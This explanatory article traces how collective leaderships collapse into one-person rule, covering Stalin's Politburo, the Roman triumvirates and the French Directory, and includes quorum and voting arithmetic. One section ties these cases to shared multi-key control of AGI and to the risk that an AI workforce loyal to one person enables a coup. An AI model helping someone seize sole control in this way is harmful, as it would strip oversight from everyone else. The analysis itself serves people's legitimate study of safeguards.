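# Collapse of collective leadership into one-person rule

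## What collective leadership is and how one member can take it over

Collective leadership is rule by a small body whose members are formally equal, or whose head cannot act without the others. Such bodies governed Rome for parts of the first century BC, France in the late 1790s and the Soviet Union after Stalin's death in 1953, and one governs Switzerland today. Many ended with a single member in command. Some of these members abolished the body by force, while others let it keep meeting under its old name and rules but made the decisions elsewhere.

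Twentieth-century examples come from communist parties and armies. *How Personalist Politics is Changing Democracies* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists Laos, Vietnam and post-Mao China, along with the former juntas (ruling committees of officers) of Argentina, Brazil and Nigeria.

A plural executive is a collective leadership that a constitution sets up as the executive branch of a state. Switzerland's is the Federal Council, whose seven members parliament elects. *Executive-Legislative Relations* (Lijphart, 2012) sorts thirty-six democracies into parliamentary and presidential ones, and this arrangement makes Switzerland the only country that fits neither type. The Soviet Politburo, by contrast, was a committee of the ruling party. It outranked the formal government because party bodies had displaced the leading state organ after Lenin died.

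Personalization is the gradual shift of decisions, appointments and control of force from a group to one person. According to *Personalisation of power, neoliberalism and the production of corruption* (Ahmad Khair, Haniffa and colleagues, 2017), Mahathir Mohamad, prime minister of Malaysia from 1981 to 2003, filled the most important cabinet posts with loyalists and in 1998 took over the home and finance ministries himself. One-person rule is the end state, in which no colleague or body can block or remove the leader in practice. CNAS gives the example of Russia under Vladimir Putin, who since 2000 has stripped the legislature, the courts and the regional governments of their power to check him. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) write that personalization can happen under any type of regime and can stop short of one-person rule.

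The political scientist Graeme Gill distinguishes a strong chairman from a sole ruler by how the leader treats his colleagues. In *Dictators and Leadership* (2019), a "predominant" leader is clearly the most powerful person in the group but generally works through it, while a "dominant" leader overrides the others whenever he likes and is stronger than all of them combined. Gill concedes that the distinction is messy in practice. A leader may be dominant in foreign policy but not in farming, and he may have the power to override everyone for some time before he uses it. Colleagues and outside observers can therefore be late in noticing that he has become dominant.

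### Overthrow and erosion

A member who overthrows the body acts openly, usually with soldiers, so everyone affected knows that it happened and when. Napoleon Bonaparte and his allies overthrew the five-man French Directory this way in 1799.

In erosion, the collective body survives, but its members lose their independence or no longer make the decisions. The Politburo of the early 1930s is the best-documented case. During the 1920s, Stalin defeated one opposition group after another, partly on policy and partly by using his control of the party bureaucracy to influence who sat in the Congress and the Central Committee. These larger party bodies formally settled disputes. By the end of 1930, the veteran Bolsheviks who opposed him had lost their Politburo seats. All thirteen members of December 1930 won re-election in February 1934, one with reduced status, and only one newcomer joined.

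In 1933 and 1934, Gill reports, the Politburo met far less often than before and handled far fewer questions in session. Its members increasingly made decisions by approving circulated papers or confirming what others had already settled. The main discussions moved to Stalin's office, where they took up more than a full working day in an average week. Politburo members had no right to attend these meetings, as they did Politburo sessions. Most people seem to have come by invitation, when Stalin and his closest associates were discussing their area.

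The other members still acted independently at this stage. They argued hard over budgets and resources, often without Stalin taking a side, and they kept governing during the two or more months he spent away from Moscow each year. Gill finds little sign that they feared him, and dates his dominance only from about the end of 1934. This makes the case more worrying for anyone designing a committee, because Stalin's colleagues gave up the formal meeting while they still had some power to insist on it, and the new arrangement must have seemed convenient.

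Colleagues sometimes hand over power by formal decision. In 1943 the Chinese Communist leadership authorized Mao alone to resolve matters before the party Secretariat, and two years later the party wrote his ideas into its constitution as a guide for all its work. Even so, Mao governed for years afterwards alongside veterans who disputed policy with him.

Political scientists classify the methods of erosion in slightly different ways. Ahmad Khair and colleagues take three from the work of Dan Slater: packing an institution with one's own people, rigging its procedures so that nobody can compete for the leadership, and circumventing it by giving its work to someone else. Stalin's office meetings are a clear case of circumvention. Malaysia's cabinet suffered mostly from packing, and a critic they quote called it "a rubber-stamp institution that gives legitimacy to government policies". *Personnel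 Management, Institutional Engineering, and Coercion* (Richter, Llanos and colleagues, 2025) uses the three categories in its title. This list has the advantage of including force, which a leader may use against individual colleagues without attacking the body itself.

### The powers that matter

Six powers recur in the cases from Rome to present-day China.

- The power to appoint and remove members determines who votes. A loyalist appointment fills a seat with someone who depends on the leader and so does not vote independently.
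- Control of armed force determines whether colleagues can back an objection with a threat. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *How Dictatorships Work*, argue that a military dictator has to consult his fellow officers when many of them command troops of their own, because together they can credibly threaten to oust him.
- Control of information and the agenda lets one person settle a question before the others have seen it. Stalin's Secretariat resolved many routine matters, and some important ones, which then went out in the Politburo's name.
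- Emergency powers let a leader act before the group has met, and often let him judge when the emergency is over. Richter and colleagues drew their cases of leaders expanding their power, in El Salvador, Ghana, South Korea and Zimbabwe, from the COVID-19 pandemic.
- An appeal to a wider body or to the public gives a leader who might lose in the small group a second audience. Mao often called regional officials together for ad hoc meetings when he was away from Beijing.
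- Succession control is the power to decide who replaces a leader or member, and when. PRI (2022), an American public radio organization, reported research by Leber and colleagues suggesting that a new leader is less likely to overturn power-sharing if an entrenched old guard still has influence over him.

The other members hold some of these powers too. Most of them also run a ministry, an army or a security service, and Gill points out that this gives them expertise, a constituency and some say in how a question comes before the group. A leader may hesitate to dismiss the head of the secret police for fear of what the secret police would do, and he also needs people to run the departments.

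Leaders who take personal control most often start by rewarding loyalty with jobs and promotions. *Personalism in Dictatorships*, by Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, tracks 466 dictators between 1950 and 2010 using eight signs of personal control over the ruling party, the government and the security forces. On the civilian side, 166 leaders began by making office depend on personal loyalty, 83 percent of them in their first year. The next most common first step was founding a new party, which 17 leaders did. In the military, 139 leaders began with loyalty-based promotions alone and seven with purges alone. Those seven lasted 3.7 years on average, while the 29 leaders who purged as a second step, typically about six years after their first, lasted 16 years.

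The long average tenures do not prove that waiting to purge keeps a leader in office, because a leader who purges in his sixth year has by definition survived six years. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda also note that short-lived leaders have less time to accumulate power. Their definition of a purge is narrow. It covers officers whom the leader imprisons or kills without a fair trial, while forcing officers from rival groups into retirement counts as loyalty-based promotion. In the broader sense, a purge is any removal of members or officials in order to change who holds power, whatever the stated reason, and such purges probably come early more often than the averages suggest. Many of the 466 also never sat on a committee of equals. Even so, the finding that leaders usually start with appointments, which look like ordinary administration, still applies to collective leadership.

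The dataset also includes 93 leaders who made none of these moves. The longest-serving was Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union for eighteen years.

### Five seats and three votes

Appointments matter so much because, in a body that votes, a leader needs only enough of his colleagues on his side to win. Gill (2018), in *Collective Leadership in Soviet Politics*, makes a related criticism of formal models, such as Svolik's in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, which set a dictator on one side and his allies on the other. In reality, some of the allies support the leader, some oppose him, and some do either depending on the issue.

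In a committee of five that decides by three votes, the leader has one vote, like everyone else. If two other seats fall vacant and he fills both with people who will lose their positions if they cross him, he controls three votes and therefore every decision, even though the voting rule is the same and the members are still formally equal. The two independent members can speak, vote and record their dissent, but they cannot change the outcome.

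If a decision needs four votes instead, the same leader with the same two dependents is one vote short, so he has to win over one of the two independents each time. If the independents vote together, they have a blocking vote, meaning enough votes to stop a decision but not enough to make one. The leader has also had a blocking vote since he acquired his first dependent.

In general, if a body has *n* members and needs *q* votes, a leader with one vote can pass anything once he has *q* − 1 dependents, and can block anything once he has *n* − *q*. For five members this gives:

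| Votes needed | Dependents the leader needs to pass any decision | Dependents the leader needs to block any decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

Raising the voting threshold makes it harder for one member to control the body, but it also lets a smaller minority block decisions. If removing the leader also takes four votes, he needs only one member who depends on him to stay in place.

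Suppose the committee fills its own vacancies under the same three-vote rule. The leader can then gain his two dependents through appointments. When the first seat falls empty, four members remain, and he must persuade two of his three colleagues to accept his candidate. For the second vacancy, he already has his own vote and his first appointee's, so he needs only one more. For a third, he needs no further votes. The colleagues who agreed to the first appointment may have thought they were conceding little.

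Under the four-vote rule, all four remaining members must agree to every replacement, so a single independent member can block any appointment. But the seat then stays empty. If another member leaves, the remaining three cannot reach four votes and the committee can't decide anything, which gives whoever holds emergency powers a good opportunity to take over.

A rule that counts only the members in office avoids that deadlock, but it lets vacancies reduce the number of votes a leader needs. With two of the five seats vacant, a majority of the remaining three is two, so the leader needs one dependent instead of two. The quorum, the number of members who must be present or in office for a body to act lawfully, can therefore matter as much as the number of votes.

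These counts assume that a leader's dependents stay dependent. An appointee who spends years running an army or a ministry may build his own following and start to vote as he pleases, unless the leader can still remove him. A count of loyalists can also understate a leader's control, as it would have with Stalin. He usually spoke last in the Politburo, and once he had given his opinion, his colleagues generally accepted it, including men who were not simply his dependents.

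### Why people planning shared control of AGI study these cases

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all mental work. Some proposals would put such a system under a multi-key body, a group in which a set number of members must consent before anyone can use it. The five-seat committee with a four-vote rule is a small example. A member who wanted sole control of such a body could try to pack it, withhold information from it or leave its seats empty. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators today depend on other people, since armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. Forethought's edition of the report warns that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to one person or a small group above law and institutions. A takeover would then be harder to prevent, because a member with such a workforce could do without many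 of the officers and officials whose refusal has sometimes stopped a leader.

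## Rome's two triumvirates, 60–27 BC

Citizens of the Roman Republic elected two consuls to command armies and preside over the senate. Roman tradition held that the pair had replaced a king, and the rules of the office made it hard for another king to emerge. Each consul could block the other, and both stepped down after a year. In an emergency a consul could name a dictator with sole command, but only for six months. Benario (1975) points out in *Octavian's Status in 32 B.C.* that these early dictators had to resign on time even if the crisis continued.

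Between 60 and 27 BC a few commanders got around both the requirement to share office with a colleague and the limit on how long they could hold it. Historians call their alliances the First and Second Triumvirates, from the Latin for "three men", although both names are modern. The first was a private pact between Pompey, Crassus and Caesar, with no legal standing. Antony, Octavian and Lepidus formed the second, which was a public office created by law. Each alliance ended in a war between its last two members.

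### The pact of 60 BC

In 60 BC three politicians each wanted something the senate would not give them. Pompey, a celebrated general, needed land for his veterans and approval for the settlements he had made in the east. Crassus, one of the richest men in Rome, was the patron of businessmen who had bid too much for the right to collect taxes in Asia and now wanted a discount. Caesar was about to become consul, and his opponents had arranged to give him a hostile colleague and a trivial assignment afterwards. Pompey and Crassus were rivals, so Caesar acted as go-between. At some point between July 60 and January 59 BC, the three secretly agreed to support one another.

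Caesar's year as consul showed that a colleague's veto could fail to restrain a consul. When his opponent Cato filibustered a land bill in the senate, Caesar took it straight to the popular assembly. Bibulus, the other consul, came to stop the vote with three tribunes, officials who could veto legislation. A crowd threw him off the platform and smashed the bundles of rods that symbolized his authority, and the bill passed. The next day the senate refused to annul it. Bibulus later shut himself in his house and announced bad omens for every remaining voting day, which in principle should have stopped all legislation.

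Caesar carried on, and Pompey's eastern settlement was approved. The tax collectors got a third off what they owed, and Caesar received a five-year command in northern Italy and Illyricum, to which the senate added Gaul beyond the Alps. The bills on his command met little resistance, probably because his opponents were boycotting public business.

The pact never gave the allies control of Rome. Bibulus's protests made them unpopular, and by 56 BC both consuls were hostile to them. That year Caesar met Crassus at Ravenna and Pompey at Luca, in the south of Caesar's province, and the three renewed the bargain. Pompey and Crassus would be consuls in 55 BC and then take commands in Spain and Syria, while Caesar would keep his command for another five years. One of the sitting consuls ruled that Pompey and Crassus had missed the deadline for candidates. A friendly tribune then vetoed the elections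 until that consul's term ran out, and soldiers on leave from Gaul arrived in time for the vote. The veto and the annual term, which existed to restrain powerful men, had both helped the allies.

Crassus died in 53 BC while invading the Parthian empire from Syria. Pompey and Caesar stayed on good terms for some time, even though Julia, Caesar's daughter and Pompey's wife, had died, and even after Pompey became sole consul in 52 BC. But Pompey gradually moved towards Caesar's enemies, and when the senate tried to end Caesar's command in January 49 BC, Caesar marched into Italy. He won the civil war and became dictator for life. The senators who killed him in March 44 BC apparently assumed, as Pina Polo (2020) writes in *The Triumviral Period*, that his death would be enough to restore the old Republic.

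### The office of 43 BC

Caesar's heir, Octavian, was still in his teens. In the *Res Gestae*, his account of his career, he recalled raising an army in 44 BC "on my own initiative and at my own charges". The senate used his troops against Mark Antony, who had been consul with Caesar, but lost control of Octavian when both consuls of 43 BC died in the campaign. He marched on Rome, secured a consulship, and reached an agreement with Antony and with Lepidus, another of Caesar's generals.

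A law, the lex Titia, put their agreement into effect on 27 November 43 BC. It gave the three men the same power as consuls for five years, with the task of setting the state in order. According to Appian's *Civil Wars*, a history from the second century AD, they had entered Rome on successive days, each with a legion and a bodyguard. A tribune proposed the law to an assembly among these soldiers, and Appian says it passed at once, with no time for anyone to consider it.

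As Pina Polo notes, the triumvirs' actual powers went well beyond a consul's. They could issue binding edicts, punish without appeal, and appoint magistrates and provincial governors. Pairs of consuls still took office beneath them. Girardet's study of Octavian's legal position, *Der Rechtsstatus Oktavians im Jahre 32 v. Chr.* (1990), argues that the usual procedures for filling posts and passing laws survived more than historians used to think, though the triumvirs made sure of the upper hand. The text of the law does not survive, so it is uncertain what rules, if any, it contained for settling a disagreement among the three or replacing one of them.

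The new rulers started with proscriptions, published lists of people whom anyone could kill for a reward. Appian counts 17 names at first, 130 more on the night the law passed and another 150 a little later, for a total of 297 before further additions. In his version of the edict, a free man earned 25,000 drachmas per head, and a slave earned 10,000 drachmas, his freedom and his master's citizen rights. Cassius Dio, a historian of the early third century, describes the triumvirs exchanging friends for enemies "as if at a market". Lepidus's brother came first on the list and Antony's uncle second, but both escaped. Octavian gave up Cicero, the orator who had persuaded the senate to back him against Antony.

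These trades are a reason not to rely too heavily on rules of joint consent. If all three had to approve each name, any of them could have protected his friends, but each cared more about having an enemy killed. The killings probably also removed senators who could later have supported a weaker triumvir against a stronger one.

The triumvirs' shares of provinces and legions were unequal almost from the start. Antony took most of Gaul, Lepidus took Spain and southern Gaul, and Octavian took Africa, Sardinia and Sicily. Appian reports that Lepidus agreed to keep three of his ten legions to guard Rome and to give four to Antony and three to Octavian, who were going east to fight Caesar's assassins. Antony and Octavian won at Philippi in October 42 BC. Lepidus had no share in the victory, and Dio attributes his loss of standing to this. Antony then took southern Gaul from him, and Octavian took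 Spain. Lepidus eventually received Africa and was still their equal in law.

Antony and Octavian nearly went to war in 40 BC, when Octavian's garrison at Brundisium refused to let Antony's fleet land. The troops on both sides urged their leaders to settle, and the two men divided the empire into east and west and left Africa to Lepidus.

The second triumvirate's five-year term ran out on the last day of 38 BC, and none of the three men stepped down. In the summer of 37 BC Antony and Octavian met at Tarentum, without Lepidus, and extended the term for another five years. Appian contradicts himself on whether the people approved the extension. In one of the passages that Benario collects, the triumvirs no longer bothered to ask them, and in another the people ratified it. Benario thinks the renewal was backdated to January to cover the gap. In the meantime, he writes, nobody could challenge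 the three, because "they controlled all the military might of the empire".

### The removal of Lepidus

In 36 BC Lepidus brought an army from Africa to help Octavian take Sicily from Sextus Pompey. Sextus, a son of Caesar's old rival, had been using his fleet to cut off Italy's grain. Octavian's admiral, Agrippa, destroyed that fleet in September. At Messana, Agrippa wanted to wait for Octavian before accepting the garrison's surrender, but Lepidus granted terms himself. Appian says he let the defeated soldiers join his own men in plundering the city all night. The defeated soldiers then joined his army, bringing it to twenty-two legions, and he claimed Sicily. According to *The Fall of Lepidus*, an online essay, the defections gave him a limited military advantage over Octavian.

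Octavian entered Lepidus's camp with a few followers to win over the troops. The soldiers let him in because they thought he had come in peace, but in Dio's account they disliked what he said and killed some of his men before reinforcements rescued him. He kept trying, and the soldiers soon deserted Lepidus. Octavian then removed Lepidus from the triumvirate and took his provinces, but let him keep his life, his property and the office of chief priest. Nobody replaced Lepidus as triumvir. Antony was far away, fighting the Parthians, and his side could only complain later.

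### Octavian's authority in 32 BC

Most historians think the renewed term ended on 31 December 33 BC. Antony went on calling himself triumvir, while Octavian dropped the title. Antony had offered to resign if Octavian would do the same. Kearsley suggests in *Octavian in the Year 32 BC* that this offer pushed Octavian to show good faith once the term was over.

Both consuls of 32 BC were Antony's supporters. Girardet reconstructs what followed from Dio, who is often the only source. On 1 January the consul Sosius attacked Octavian in the senate, and only a tribune's veto prevented action against him. Octavian, who had left Rome, came back with soldiers and friends carrying hidden weapons, sat down between the two consuls and denounced Antony. The consuls fled east with several hundred senators.

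The senators who stayed behind stripped Antony of his command and the consulship he was due to hold in 31 BC. They declared war only on Cleopatra, the queen of Egypt and Antony's ally, which let Octavian avoid announcing another civil war. He defeated Antony and Cleopatra at sea off Actium, in western Greece, in September 31 BC. They killed themselves the next summer as he took Egypt.

Historians have argued for more than a century about whether Octavian had any legal authority when he took that seat between the consuls. The usual date for the end of the term, December 33 BC, relies heavily on the *Res Gestae*, in which Octavian says he was triumvir for ten consecutive years. An official list of consuls agrees, but it dates from his reign. Benario assumes that Octavian told the truth, since people who remembered the period could have exposed a lie. That is reasonable but hardly decisive,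 because Octavian had no rivals left. Emilio Gabba put the end a year later, which fits Appian's remark that two years of the term remained at the start of 33 BC.

Even with an agreed date, the effect of the expiry is unclear. Theodor Mommsen, the nineteenth-century authority on Roman public law, held that the triumvirs kept their powers until they resigned. Benario finds no historical evidence for this, but the question is still open. In *Никаких ограничений?* ("No Limits?"), Frolov (2024) examines whether the triumvirate was an office with no fixed end. Ronald Syme and others treated the deadline as binding and Octavian's conduct in the senate as a coup.

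Girardet also treats the deadline as binding, but denies that there was a coup. In his view, Octavian lost his civil powers but kept his military command, as any provincial governor would until a successor arrived, provided he did not cross Rome's sacred boundary. Girardet thinks Octavian stayed outside it, and infers this partly from his delay in holding the triumph he was owed, but admits that the evidence is very poor. Benario says nobody knows which side of the boundary the senate met on. Kearsley follows Girardet and concludes that Octavian never acted illegally in 32 BC, but notes that his legions in Italy gave his wishes added force.

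Benario doubts that the consuls could have moved against Octavian if he had still been triumvir. If that is right, the end of the term gave his opponents a real opportunity, though they lost it within weeks, first to a tribune's veto and then to armed men in the senate. The historian K.-E. Petzold seems to go too far in dismissing the end date as irrelevant to how we should judge that year.

### Why neither alliance lasted

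The most common explanation is that soldiers were loyal to their commanders and not to the state. This accounts for a great deal, including Caesar's invasion of Italy and Octavian's private army. But the soldiers also wanted land and money, which the senate had been slow to provide and their generals promised, so another general could win them over with a better offer. Lepidus gained several legions by letting them loot Messana and lost his whole army soon afterwards. Soldiers also held the second alliance together for a while by pressing Antony and Octavian to make peace in 43 and 40 BC. Generals had commanded armies like these throughout both alliances, so the soldiers' loyalty can't by itself explain why the final wars came when they did.

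The fall from three members to two fits the timing better. Pompey and Caesar went to war about four years after Crassus died, and Antony and Octavian broke openly a little over three years after Lepidus lost power. In a group of three, anyone who attacks one colleague has to worry about how the other will respond, and in a 2008 game-theory model, three roughly equal members can hold together where two cannot. But Lepidus was far from equal after Philippi, and his presence did not prevent the crisis of 40 BC. Sextus Pompey may have mattered more to the balance, although he was never a triumvir. Antony and Octavian both courted him in 40 BC, and Antony later seems to have tried to keep him and Octavian evenly matched. The Sicilian campaign removed Sextus and Lepidus within weeks of each other. The number of independent armies therefore probably mattered more than the number of seats.

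The failure to enforce term limits explains less of the collapse. The gap between the triumvirs' terms in 37 BC did them no visible harm, and when the senate tried to end Caesar's command in 49 BC, the attempt led to civil war. To make a commander leave on time, someone else needed enough troops to force him out, or his own soldiers had to refuse to follow him.

### The settlement of 27 BC

After Actium, Octavian no longer had a rival with an army, but he still had to repair a reputation damaged by confiscations and killings. In 28 BC he cancelled the triumvirs' decrees. *Augustan Notes Key Passages and a Timeline* reproduces a passage in which the historian Tacitus remarks that Octavian did so once he felt "his power secure". A gold coin of that year bore the claim that he had given the Roman people back their laws and rights.

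In January 27 BC Octavian formally gave up his exceptional powers. He later described this as transferring the Republic "from my own control to the will of the senate". The senate gave him the name Augustus and a ten-year command over the provinces that contained most of the legions. He had this command renewed for the rest of his life. Pina Polo calls the result a de facto monarchy with a republican facade.

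Rome went on electing two consuls a year, and for several years Augustus was one of them. Consuls had held both military and civil power, at least in law. Girardet argues that Augustus ended this with a statute, probably in 18 BC, that left the two consuls able to check each other but without an army to command.

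## France from five directors to one consul for life, 1795–1804

In 1795 the French divided executive power among five directors for much the same reason that the Romans had divided a king's power between two consuls. The National Convention, the assembly that had ruled France since 1792, had let Robespierre and the Committee of Public Safety govern through mass executions. The committee was itself a collective of twelve members, whom the Convention reappointed every month. After overthrowing Robespierre in July 1794, the Convention wrote a new constitution. It shared power among five men to limit what any one person or faction could do, according to *Constitution of the Year III (1795)*, an edition of the text on the university website Liberty, Equality, Fraternity.

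### The rules of 1795

Anderson (1904), in *The Constitutions and Other Select Documents Illustrative of the History of France*, translates the rules in full. The legislature had two houses. The Council of Five Hundred proposed laws, and the 250 members of the Council of Ancients, all aged forty or over, accepted or rejected them. To fill each seat on the five-man Directory, the Five Hundred drew up a list of ten names by secret ballot, and the Ancients picked one.

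One director left each year and could not return for five years. Since all five had started together, they drew lots in the first four years to decide who left. They took turns chairing the Directory for three months at a time, and at least three had to be present for it to act. No director could command troops, either in office or for two years afterwards.

The nomination process was easy to manipulate. Archontology's *France*, an online reference on officeholders, records that the Five Hundred sent the Ancients over fifty names for the first five seats. By most accounts, republicans had padded the list with obscure men, which left the Ancients little choice.

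The constitution also had no lawful way to settle a serious conflict between the directors and the legislature. The directors could not veto a law, dissolve either council or submit a draft bill, and they had two days to publish whatever the councils passed. The councils could not dismiss a director over policy, only send him for trial before a High Court. Voters replaced a third of the legislature every year, so its majority could change quickly, but a hostile majority would normally need three years to replace three directors. Emmanuel Sieyès, a leading constitutional thinker, had proposed a special jury to strike down unconstitutional acts, but the Convention rejected it. To amend the constitution, both councils had to agree to a proposal three times, at intervals of at least three years.

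### Fructidor: three directors against two

In the spring 1797 elections, monarchists won 182 seats and republicans 34. The new legislature filled that year's vacancy on the Directory with François Barthélemy, a moderate royalist. Another director, Lazare Carnot, wanted to compromise with the new majority. The other three, Paul Barras, Jean-François Reubell and Louis-Marie de La Révellière-Lépeaux, could still outvote them.

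Barras, Reubell and La Révellière might not have kept their majority for long. The next draw, in 1798, would remove one of the four remaining founding directors, and they were three of the four. If the draw was fair, they had a three-in-four chance of losing a seat to the legislature's nominee and losing control of the Directory.

Barras and his two allies on the Directory turned to the army. The constitution barred them from bringing troops within about sixty kilometers of the legislature without its permission, but in July 1797 soldiers from General Hoche's army entered this zone. Napoleon Bonaparte, then commanding in Italy, sent General Augereau to lead the operation in Paris. Before dawn on 4 September, or 18 Fructidor in the revolutionary calendar, Augereau's men occupied the legislature. They arrested Barthélemy, but Carnot escaped. Three directors made a quorum, so Barras and his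 allies could act as the Directory without the other two.

The remaining deputies then annulled the elections in 49 departments, the main administrative districts of France. By the usual count, 177 deputies lost their seats. The legislature also ordered 65 people deported without trial, including the two directors and 53 deputies, and elected two reliable republicans to fill the vacancies on the Directory. According to *Révolution française*, the coup's main consequence was a return to revolutionary government in a somewhat milder form, with new measures against nobles and further deportations of priests.

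### The purges of 1798 and 1799

The directors had relied on the left to defeat the royalists, and in 1798 the left did well at the polls. This time the directors and their allies in the legislature acted before the new deputies arrived. In March, according to Archontology, the councils brought forward the drawing of lots and the election of the new director so that the outgoing legislature would choose him. On 11 May that legislature also excluded 106 left-wing deputies. Where government supporters had walked out and held their own electoral assembly, it could recognize their candidates as the winners.

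The new timetable caused trouble a year later. Under it, the councils had elected Jean-Baptiste Treilhard as a director on 15 May 1798, and nobody objected at the time. But former legislators had to wait a year before joining the Directory, and Treilhard had left the Five Hundred on 19 May 1797, so he was a few days short. He would probably have qualified under the old timetable, which put the draw itself on 19 May.

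By June 1799 France was losing battles abroad, and another election had gone against the directors. The councils now used the mistake about Treilhard's dates to remove him. The Five Hundred voted for his removal at about eleven at night on 16 June, and the Ancients agreed between one and two the next morning. On 18 June, threats of prosecution forced La Révellière and Philippe-Antoine Merlin to resign. Louis Gohier, Roger Ducos and Jean-François Moulin replaced the three directors. Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *Council of Elders* calls this the councils' own coup.

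The other two directors were Barras and Sieyès, who had replaced Reubell in May. Sieyès wanted a new constitution and would not wait years for a lawful amendment. He therefore needed a general, and Bonaparte returned from Egypt in October.

### Brumaire, 9–10 November 1799

The plotters began by using the Ancients' constitutional power to move the legislature out of Paris. Neither the directors nor the Five Hundred could overrule such an order. From the day the Ancients issued it, neither council could debate in the old location, and any director who delayed it committed a crime.

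Early in the morning of 9 November, 18 Brumaire, the president of the Ancients told his colleagues about a dangerous anarchist plot. The review *Jacques-Olivier Boudon (dir.), Brumaire. La prise du pouvoir de Bonaparte* (2003) quotes the historian Jean Tulard, who writes that to justify what followed, the police had spread rumors of a conspiracy by the radical Jacobins. According to Napoleon-Empire's *18 Brumaire Year VIII (November 9, 1799)*, the Ancients then voted in quick succession to move both councils to Saint-Cloud, a former royal palace outside Paris, and to put Bonaparte in command of the troops in the capital. They had no right to appoint him, because the constitution gave control of the armed forces to the Directory.

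The Five Hundred met later that morning. Their president, Bonaparte's brother Lucien, had the decree read and closed the session, since further debate would have been illegal.

The directors could still have resisted if three of them had stood together. Sieyès and Ducos were part of the plot and resigned. Gohier and Moulin waited for Barras before deciding what to do, but he never came, and around midday he resigned too. History Today's *Napoleon takes Power in France* reports that Talleyrand, the former foreign minister, had two million francs to bribe Barras but kept the money. With only two members left, the Directory had no quorum, and the councils that could have filled the vacancies were not due to meet until the next day. Soldiers under General Moreau held Gohier and Moulin in their official residence.

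The quorum of three that had let three directors purge the other two in 1797 now let Barras disable the Directory by resigning. Anyone writing a quorum rule for a body whose members must act jointly would have to guard against both.

On 10 November about 6,000 soldiers surrounded Saint-Cloud. The rooms were not ready, so the councils did not meet until early afternoon, and the coup's opponents used the delay to organize. In the Five Hundred, deputies swore one by one to uphold the constitution. At around four o'clock Bonaparte gave a confused speech to the Ancients and then walked into the Five Hundred with a few soldiers. Deputies jostled him and shouted that he should be outlawed, and his soldiers pulled him out.

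Lucien went outside and told the troops that armed deputies were terrorizing the rest. Between five and six o'clock soldiers cleared the hall.

The plotters still wanted a vote, so at about nine in the evening they assembled the members of the Five Hundred they could find. By midnight these members had passed a law abolishing the Directory and expelling 61 deputies. The law gave the directors' powers to three provisional consuls, Sieyès, Ducos and Bonaparte, and adjourned the legislature until 20 February. The Ancients approved it between midnight and one. *Introduction* (2004), in a journal of French Revolution history, notes that the constitution of 1795 had few defenders afterwards. One of them, the democrat Victor Bach, was so distressed by the coup that he killed himself.

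### Three consuls and one decision

The provisional consuls were equal in law. Sieyès expected to design the new constitution and wanted to give Bonaparte a grand but mostly ceremonial post, which Bonaparte refused. On 12 December, Bonaparte imposed his own version of the constitution, "shunting the other two consuls aside", according to *Bonaparte imposes the text of 21 Frimaire* (Liberty, Equality, Fraternity). Sieyès and Ducos went to the new Senate.

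The new constitution kept three consuls and set their terms at ten years. It named Bonaparte First Consul, Jean-Jacques Cambacérès Second and Charles-François Lebrun Third, though Lebrun got only five years. The First Consul alone appointed and dismissed ministers, ambassadors, military officers and local administrators. He also appointed most judges, though he could not remove them. On other government business the Second and Third Consuls had only "a consultative voice". They signed a register to record their presence and could write their opinions in it, but "after that the decision of the First Consul suffices".

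Bonaparte therefore did not need colleagues who depended on him to control these decisions, and the other two consuls could not block him even if they agreed with each other. Their presence may still have reassured people who did not want a dictator. Their salaries were a better indication of their position, since each received three-tenths of the First Consul's salary.

### Plebiscites

Bonaparte asked the public to approve each major increase in his power through a plebiscite, in which citizens voted yes or no on a question the government had written. They could not choose a different arrangement, such as three consuls with equal powers. A leader with millions of votes behind him could claim a better mandate than any colleague or assembly.

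The constitution of 1799 took effect in late December, well before the government announced the result of the first plebiscite in February 1800. The official figures were 3,011,007 in favor and 1,562 against, and Anderson still gave the yes vote as over three million in 1904. In 1972 the historian Claude Langlois checked the local returns and found only about 1.5 million yes votes, fewer than the 1.8 million or so who had approved the constitution of 1793. The interior ministry, then under Lucien Bonaparte, had added roughly 900,000 to the civilian total and credited the armed forces with about half a million more.

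In May 1802, with France at peace, the Senate offered Bonaparte another ten years as First Consul. He replied that he would accept this "new sacrifice" only if the people wished it. The three consuls then asked voters a different question: "Shall Napoleon Bonaparte be Consul for life?" The Senate had never offered a life term, but it could hardly object once the public had voted.

| Plebiscite | Question | Official yes votes | Official no votes |
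|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | The new constitution | 3.01 million | about 1,600 |
| 1802 | Bonaparte as consul for life | 3.65 million | about 8,300 |
| 1804 | A hereditary empire | over 3.5 million | about 2,600 |

These votes would not have been free even if the count had been honest. Citizens signed their names in open registers at town halls and other public offices, where officials could see who had voted no. In December 1851 Bonaparte's nephew Louis-Napoleon held a plebiscite after his own coup. He first announced open registers but switched to a secret ballot two days later. Although he had put a third of the country under martial law and closed most opposition newspapers, about 8 percent of civilian and military voters said no, compared with about 0.05 percent in the official result of 1800. The secret ballot probably explains a good part of the difference, but not all of it, because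 many other things had changed in fifty years.

After the vote of 1802, a Senate decree made all three consuls' posts lifelong and gave Bonaparte extensive control over the succession. When a junior consul's seat fell vacant, Bonaparte proposed one candidate, then a second if the Senate refused, then a third whom it had to accept. He could choose his own successor in the same way during his lifetime, but if he instead left a sealed name to be opened after his death, the Senate could refuse it. The decree also let him appoint senators directly, up to a total of 120. The Senate could now dissolve the other two legislative chambers, but only when the government proposed it.

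The consulship ended in May 1804. The Senate's text, reproduced in Buffalo State's *Constitution of the Year XII*, entrusts "the government of the French Republic" to an emperor and makes the title hereditary in Bonaparte's family. Voters could accept or reject the hereditary title, but not the rest of the document. Cambacérès and Lebrun became archchancellor and archtreasurer, offices with high rank and largely ceremonial duties.

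### Did its design doom the Directory?

Many historians have blamed the constitution of 1795. Every spring, voters could give the directors' enemies control of the legislature, and neither the directors nor the legislature could call a new election or force the other out over policy. The historian Patrice Gueniffey's account of Brumaire partly resembles this view. Jourdan (2008) reports in *Le Dix-huit Brumaire de Napoléon Bonaparte* that Gueniffey regards the coup as a rather tense way of resolving a grave crisis of the state. He compares it to May 1958, when a revolt by settlers and soldiers in Algiers brought down France's Fourth Republic.

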